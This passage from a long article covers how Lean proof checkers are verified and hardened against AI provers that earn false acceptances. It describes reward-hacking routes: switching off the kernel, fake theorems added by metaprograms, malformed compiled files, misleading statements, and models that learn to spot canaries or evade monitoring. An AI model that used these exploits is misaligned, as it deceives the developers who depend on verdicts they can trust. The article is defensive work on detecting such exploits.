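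Carneiro's project is older and more ambitious. It states Lean's rules formally and aims to prove that they are consistent and that lean4lean implements them. Because lean4lean follows the official kernel so closely, we would also learn a good deal about the official kernel's algorithm from a finished proof.

The work has already exposed one soundness bug, which Carneiro found because he could not complete a proof. *Lean4Lean* explains that Lean stores some facts about each expression in a few bits of a 64-bit number to avoid recomputing them. When a value was too large for its bits, Lean printed an error but continued with 0, the value for an expression that contains no variables.

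The function f(u) = max(0, u) leaves a type's level unchanged, so applying it about 17 million times to a variable u gives a result that still depends on u. But Lean stored the result as containing no variable. A user could then prove that the result was the same for u and for any other level v, and therefore that two different levels were equal. No ordinary user would write that expression, but anyone trying to prove that the stored value is always right has to consider it.

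A partly verified checker can still have bugs in the parts its proof doesn't cover. *Lean4Lean* reports that Carneiro had verified the main type-checking functions, but not data types, component extraction or the step that adds a new declaration to the environment. Several of the 2026 bugs were in these unverified areas. De Moura expects that completing the proof for data types would have revealed the phantom-parameter bug.

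Rocq has a similar gap. MetaRocq, its verified type checker, assumes without proof that the error-prone test for whether recursive functions stop is correct.

In October, de Moura expected the lean4lean verification to be finished within a few months. By December, Breitner had heard rumors that AI had completed the theory, but nobody had published it.

### Is it circular to verify a Lean checker in Lean?

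Bugs in the official kernel were the reason for building con-leche, but we rely on the same kernel to check con-leche's proof. A skeptic could fairly ask what we have gained by building it.

Verifying con-leche gives us much better protection against programming mistakes. The official kernel only has to check one particular development correctly, and anyone can recheck it. The Arena has a test named con-leche, apparently an export of that development. The official kernel and lean4lean both accept it, and so does a kernel that Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes as written from scratch in Rust. If con-leche still has a soundness bug, its correctness proof must contain an error that all three kernels accept, and a prover would still have to find the bug. Claude wrote the proof while trying to get the kernel to accept it, so the risk is slightly higher than it would be with a human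 author.

Doubts about Lean's logic are harder to answer in Lean. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. *Lean4Lean* points out that Lean therefore can't directly prove anything that would unconditionally imply its own soundness. Con-leche's proof avoids the obstacle by assuming the set theory behind the model is consistent.

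But if Lean's logic were inconsistent, Lean could prove any claim about con-leche, including a false one. A Lean proof can't rule this out by itself. Carneiro's 2019 consistency proof for Lean's type theory helps, although it doesn't directly apply to some features added in Lean 4. Translating con-leche's proof into a different logic and checking it there would provide stronger evidence.

### From a verified algorithm to a running program

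Con-leche's proof is about its source code as a mathematical object, but a computer runs the machine code that Lean's compiler makes from it, together with Lean's runtime and number library. These can behave differently from the source, as in the string function that Trail of Bits examined. If a verified checker relied on such a function, its proof would describe a different program from the one being run.

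Breitner responded with con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche that he made with AI. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the Rust version follows con-leche's algorithm. Con-ron needs neither Lean's compiler nor its runtime. A false proof would now have to exploit a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime and another in Rust's, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that both contain the same bug.

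This is the multiplication argument applied one layer down. It is more convincing for con-leche and con-ron than for most pairs of kernels, because the proofs cover the algorithm the two share. If that algorithm were wrong, running it in two languages would not help.

Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Sewell published Candle, a verified implementation of HOL Light, in 2022. It runs on CakeML, a version of the ML programming language whose compiler also has a correctness proof, so the guarantee covers the machine code. Candle doesn't need a second compiler for the reason con-leche does. HOL Light's small logic made the job easier, and the Candle team could build on years of earlier work on CakeML.

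Several things must still be right when con-leche and con-ron both accept a proof:

| Still trusted | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|
| Consistency of the set theory | Logicians have studied it for decades |
| The statement of con-leche's theorem | People can read it and its definitions |
| The kernel that checked con-leche's proof | Other kernels accept the same proof |
| The compilers and runtimes | Con-leche and con-ron use different ones |
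| The exporter and the tool that compares statements | A second comparison tool |
| Operating system and hardware | Other people repeat the check on other machines |
| The statement of the user's theorem | Experts review it |

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines of Lean. Mathlib already had an expert-checked statement of the hypothesis, so the main question was whether the proof was valid.

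*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log of the checks. Nanoda accepted the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, after nearly 28 minutes on 80 threads. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Lean4lean checked the 175,187 compiled modules separately. Five hit its default step limit but passed when Sutherland raised it.

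The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 could not check the proof because they didn't support one of its data types. Sutherland used a newer development version of con-leche that did. A program's correctness proof applies to one version of its code, so anyone relying on the new verdict also had to know that con-leche's correctness proof still held for the newer version.

When Sutherland last updated the log that evening, the official kernel had accepted every module but was still checking the export on a single thread. By the following afternoon, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had reported that the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers had all accepted it. Dozens of people had compiled the source and obtained the same file. Two separate tools, comparator and a new mode of con-leche,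 confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. The communities declared full confidence in the proof, based on Buzzard's four questions.

The checkers could be wrong about this theorem only if they all failed together, and one of them has been proved not to fail in the usual way. This protects against error much better than a small kernel alone would have, and it took about a day.

### Where the small trusted part goes

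If the program that does the everyday checking is verified, it no longer has to be small. Con-leche can use complicated shortcuts for speed as long as its proof covers them. But somebody still has to check con-leche's proof, and a small kernel is most useful for that job.

It is also a job that a slow kernel can do. The official kernel takes 3.6 minutes on the Arena's con-leche test. A much simpler kernel that was ten times slower would take 36 minutes and would only have to run once for each new version, so its slowness on huge projects would not matter.

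By 2009, Jared Davis had built Milawa, a prover based on this principle. It starts with a proof checker short enough for people to inspect. That checker verifies a more powerful one, which verifies a still more powerful one, and so on. The user gets the speed of the last checker but can trace its correctness back to the first.

Moving the small kernel also shields it from most of the optimization pressure. A kernel that scores a training run checks millions of files selected for getting past it, while one that only checks con-leche gets one development per version, from people who want the proof to be right. The second situation is much closer to the conditions under which soundness bugs hardly ever misled anyone.

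A search that can't exploit the verified algorithm can still exploit what surrounds it. The proof of con-leche doesn't shrink the runtime or correct a bad theorem statement, and it doesn't protect a file that nobody runs con-leche on. De Moura acknowledges that the current export method does not scale to the largest developments, and Lean's developers are working on more compact exports and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

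## How can false acceptances be caught during and after training?

Even a perfect kernel can't prevent a false acceptance if the pipeline never sends it the proof, or sends it a proof of a different statement. Most of the false acceptances involving trained provers in earlier sections happened in one of these ways, and a stricter pipeline would have prevented them. Developers can also test a pipeline before training and watch during training for signs that a model has found a way to bypass it.

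### A strict pipeline, step by step

Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs, began as a judge for a series of AI mathematics competitions. Lean's official leaderboard for AI formalization accepts a solution only if it passes comparator.

Whoever wants the theorem proved writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The solution file repeats the statement and proves it. A settings file lists the theorems to check and the axioms that their proofs may use. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, gives the steps:

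1. Build the challenge file in a sandbox and export the result as text.
2. Do the same with the solution file.
3. Compare each listed theorem's statement, and every definition it depends on, in the two exports.
4. Check that the proofs use only the permitted axioms.
5. Run the kernel on the solution's export, followed by nanoda if the user has enabled it.

The third step would have caught DeepSeek's false proofs, because the theorem was missing from the solution. The fourth step catches `sorryAx` and the extra axiom in Trail of Bits' false proof, which the editor showed with blue check marks.

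When Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, asked how Comparator worked, its developer Henrik Böving explained that a compiled Lean file contains memory addresses, which any program that loads the file follows without checking them. A malicious file could therefore take over the program that loads it and make that program print "accept". To prevent this, Comparator has a separate, sandboxed program read the compiled file and export the proof as text. A malicious file that takes over this program can still only send text to the program that decides whether to accept the proof.

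This precaution stopped Hanson's false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which both lean4checker and SafeVerify had accepted. Those tools read compiled files, so they loaded the proof's malformed number intact. Hanson reported that the exporter wrote the number out as an ordinary 4,294,967,296, and the proof no longer worked.

Apart from the kernel and the safeguards, comparator's checking logic was 176 lines long in October 2025. The safeguards rely on much more code, including the sandbox and the Linux operating system. According to the documentation, users should run comparator through an extra command because the sandbox has a vulnerability that only a later version of Linux will fix.

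Comparator can't check whether the challenge file states the intended theorem. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The statement used a subtraction that gives zero in Lean whenever the result would be negative, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upward. The proof passed all six kernel checks in an online version of comparator.

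Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, which creates another loophole. For example, a challenge might ask for a proposition A, meant to be either True or False, and a proof that A holds exactly when the Riemann hypothesis does. A solver can define A as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The documentation says that someone or something else must always review such definitions.

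### Quick checks in training, strict checks on results

In October 2025, comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a proof about an Erdős problem. That is fast enough for a final result, but Böving guessed that training would need about a second or less. Jannis Limperg, another contributor, pointed out that expensive GPUs sit idle while a developer waits for the verdicts.

Running comparator on every attempt in a training step with 8,192 attempts would take about 45 hours of processor time at 20 seconds each, or just under three minutes on a thousand cores. Running it only on the 30% that pass a quick check would cut the wait to about 50 seconds. This is a lot of computation, but not out of the question.

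Much of the kernel's work is rechecking Mathlib, so a faster tool could accept the library's theorems as axioms. Böving didn't want to offer this as an official mode, because people would no longer know what it meant for a proof to pass comparator.

Rute wanted a fast tool for training and the slow one for anything important, such as benchmark results. Rute expected that without a good fast tool, developers would unknowingly train models to exploit Lean's front end. For example, a model given feedback that its proof passed the tactics but failed the kernel might switch the kernel off.

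A strict check on the final results would expose such a model, but only after training had taught it to cheat. Rute therefore also proposed periodically running the strict check on some proofs during training. Suppose a training step accepts 2,500 proofs, of which 1% are false, and comparator rechecks 50 chosen at random. This takes about 17 minutes of processor time and has a 40% chance of finding a false proof. Over ten such steps, the chance of finding at least one is 99%.

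When Rute (2025) asked about checking practices at the end of the year in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, few people were doing anything this strict. Boris Alexeev, who had been using AI on Erdős problems, relied on manual checks or a homemade script that was "definitely easily exploitable". Thomas Zhu said that the Seed-Prover team first looked for errors, `sorry` warnings and unusual axioms, and compared statements only for final submissions. That comparison rejected a few honest proofs because a standard line at the top of the file had changed the statement slightly, so the team inspected those by hand.

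Comparator was also awkward to install. Hanson took most of a day to get it running because its parts required matching versions of Lean. Axiom Math's *comparator* describes a hosted version, which the company offers as a "slower, more thorough" alternative to its ordinary proof check.

### Canaries

A canary can expose a kernel bug that Comparator shares with the quick check and therefore misses. It is a statement known to be false, placed among the training problems so that an accepted proof of it reveals a flaw. GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify, proposed canaries in *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025), soon after DeepSeek's false proofs came to light. GasStationManager argued that ordinary training rewards a model for breaking the checker but gives no sign that the checker has been broken.

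Suppose that a developer spends 1% of 8,192 attempts on canaries, or about 82 attempts, and that the model uses an exploit in 5% of them. On average there will be about four accepted proofs of false statements. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^82 ≈ 98.5%.

If the model used the exploit in only 1% of attempts, the canaries would have a 56% chance of exposing it at each step. In the earlier growth-rate table, an exploit that starts at 1% needs at least 66 updates to reach half of all attempts, so the canaries would almost certainly expose it before then. They would take about 12,000 steps to expose an exploit that appears in one attempt in a million, but such an exploit produces very few false acceptances until it spreads.

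The calculation treats the 82 attempts as independent. DeepSeek made 32 attempts at each problem, and at that rate 82 attempts would cover only two or three canaries per step. An exploit that works only on certain kinds of problem, as DeepSeek's may have, could easily work on none of them and go undetected. It is better to use many different canaries and make only a few attempts at each.

Canaries also have to be plausible. Rute doubted that a language model would try to prove a blatantly false statement, though it might try one that is less obviously false. For example, a developer could take a competition problem whose answer is 36 and change the answer to 37. The developer should prove that the altered statement is false, since a mistake in its hypotheses could make it provable.

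GasStationManager suggested a variant that includes both a statement and its negation. If the pipeline accepts proofs of both, it must have a flaw. This works even for unsolved problems, because nobody needs to know which statement is false.

### What to do with a model that gets caught

GasStationManager worried that discarding models caught by canaries might leave only those that had "evolved" to avoid them. A post about AI alignment, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, helps show when this would happen. It describes a developer whose training methods produce an aligned model 10% of the time, and who has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If the developer discards every model that fails and starts again with another method, half of the models that pass will be aligned. But if the developer trains models to pass the test,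 and passing is easy to fake, the aligned share will probably stay near 10%.

Canaries work in much the same way. Suppose 20 of 100 training runs produce models that have learned an exploit, and canaries catch 18 of those models. Discarding those 18 leaves two bad models among 82, so their share falls from 20% to 2.4%. GasStationManager is right that the two remaining bad models avoid the canaries, but discarding the others did not cause this. If the developer instead penalized the model for each canary it "proved", the model could learn to recognize canaries and use its exploit only on other problems.

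One commenter objected that training methods tend to succeed or fail together. The same is true of provers, since a bug found in one run is likely to turn up in the next. But unlike a general test of alignment, a canary gives the developer a file that exploits the bug. The developer can repair the pipeline so that the exploit gets no reward on any problem, return to a copy of the model saved before the exploit appeared, and continue training. This seems much better than discarding models until one passes, though nobody appears to have tested either approach on a prover.

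### Attacking the verifier before training

Developers can look for flaws in a verifier before a model exploits them. Ray, whose flawed arithmetic checker appeared in the section on rare triggers, paired each deliberately flawed verifier with a stricter one. A program generated wrong answers of known kinds, such as a response with two contradictory results or a Python program that prints the expected output instead of returning it. Any answer the flawed verifier accepted and the strict one rejected was a possible exploit.

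Ray then repaired the flawed verifiers one check at a time. The table gives the share of wrong answers they accepted.

| Task | Before repairs | Most effective repair | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83% | Require a marked final answer (83% to 23%) | 0% |
| Calls to software tools | 87% | Check the values in the call (75% to 37%) | 0% |
| Short Python programs | 55% | Ignore printed output (55% to 26%) | 0% |

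Ray also ran a simple search that kept and altered the answers that earned the most reward. Against the flawed arithmetic verifier, the average reward reached 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of the same answers. The experiment did not train a language model, and Ray had planted the bugs, so it does not measure how quickly a real prover would find a flaw. The zeros in the last column apply only to the answers that Ray generated.

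One could apply the method to Lean by pairing a quick check with comparator. Rute's list of known tricks would be a good start. It includes changing a theorem's notation, switching off the kernel, adding fake theorems with a metaprogram and crashing Lean so that a theorem disappears. A quick check that accepts any of these isn't ready for training. Finding an unknown kernel bug requires a different kind of search, like those AI systems carried out in 2026.

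### Can a language model spot a fake proof?

A language model could read every proof a training run accepts, which people can't. In May 2025, GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, neither of which had access to Lean. Both models rejected the proof and pointed to the `apply?` line.

Their other reasons were less reliable. Zhu found that o3 had invented several errors, while Claude had missed real ones, such as the proof's use of the exponent 1/m, which Lean rounds down to 0 whenever m is greater than 1.

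GasStationManager then gave both models a valid proof that exactly 11 natural numbers below 1,000 have three divisors. Both understood the mathematical idea but had trouble following a long chain of tactics, and they wrongly rejected the proof. They did better on a few other proofs. The test is too small to estimate an error rate, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable.

Even a good reviewer would raise many false alarms. Suppose it flags 95% of false proofs and 1% of valid ones, and that 10 of 100,000 accepted proofs are false. It will flag nine or ten false proofs along with about 1,000 valid ones. The reviewer is still useful, because people can examine about 1,000 proofs much more easily than 100,000.

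GasStationManager also suggested training the reviewer to report its honest belief. If it gives a probability r that a proof is valid, it could receive a penalty of

(r − T)²,

where T is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. On average, the penalty is smallest when r is the reviewer's true estimate. The difficulty is that somebody has to supply T, and the verdict of a flawed checker won't do. Accepted proofs of canaries would at least provide some examples where T is certainly 0.

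### Would experts notice in time?

If every automatic check fails, experts may still spot the flaw. Max has bet Thomas that at least one flawed proof will go undetected for more than 48 hours during the year starting in September 2026. A proof counts only if at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it on Lean's forum. The flaw can be a bug anywhere in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

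Max, who has a background in formal methods and computer security, argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean proofs, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He also thinks no one can anticipate every attack. Some attacks exploit the physics of memory chips, and he can imagine an innocent-looking tactic that corrupts memory through an equally subtle side effect.

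Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, expects more soundness bugs and more cheating. But he thinks exploits tend to be brittle and that experts can examine a suspicious proof in many ways. The malformed data type in the false Collatz disproof got past the kernel, but Lean's front end rejects it if someone writes it as ordinary source code. Experts could automate this test for every declaration in a proof. They can also study comparator's exported file safely. Thomas worries more about an exploit buried in a huge proof, since a model can write 100 million lines.

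Thomas's test is good at finding malformed objects, but it would be less useful against a bug like the one in Rocq's check on recursive functions, which accepted definitions written in the ordinary way. However, Lean gained verified kernels soon after the bet began, and experts would probably run them on any important proof within a day or two, so a kernel exploit is no longer Max's best chance of winning.

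A wrong statement is more promising for Max. Some theorems, such as Axiom's classification theorem, rest on thousands of lines of definitions. If one of those lines had a subtle mistake, experts could easily take more than 48 hours to find it. Thomas concedes that he says little about this kind of failure.

The bet can't settle how good the best exploits are, because Thomas wins if nobody discovers a flaw before the year ends, even if a false proof has fooled everyone.

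### Could beating a checker teach a model to deceive?

Max and Thomas worry about what such training would do to the model. A model that has learned to defeat both Lean's kernel and a company's monitoring systems could probably fool many people too.

They report no experiment in which this happened to a prover, and Breitner called the fear that agents would secretly exploit Lean's bugs "theoretical". The closest evidence, METR and Thaman's work on other tasks, makes it plausible that a prover's cheating would spread to other work. It is weaker evidence that the model would learn to lie to people, because a model can cheat on a test without trying to mislead anyone about it.

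It also matters whether the model knows that its proof is false. Rute suspected that DeepSeek's model had "thought" `apply?` was a legitimate step. If so, training taught it a bad way to write Lean, but not how to deceive. A model that knows it is cheating, and earns more reward when nobody notices, is more dangerous. A developer could create that incentive by accident, by adding a language-model reviewer to the reward or by penalizing the model for proving canaries. The developer could greatly weaken the incentive by using the reviewer and the canaries only to decide when to stop training and repair the pipeline.
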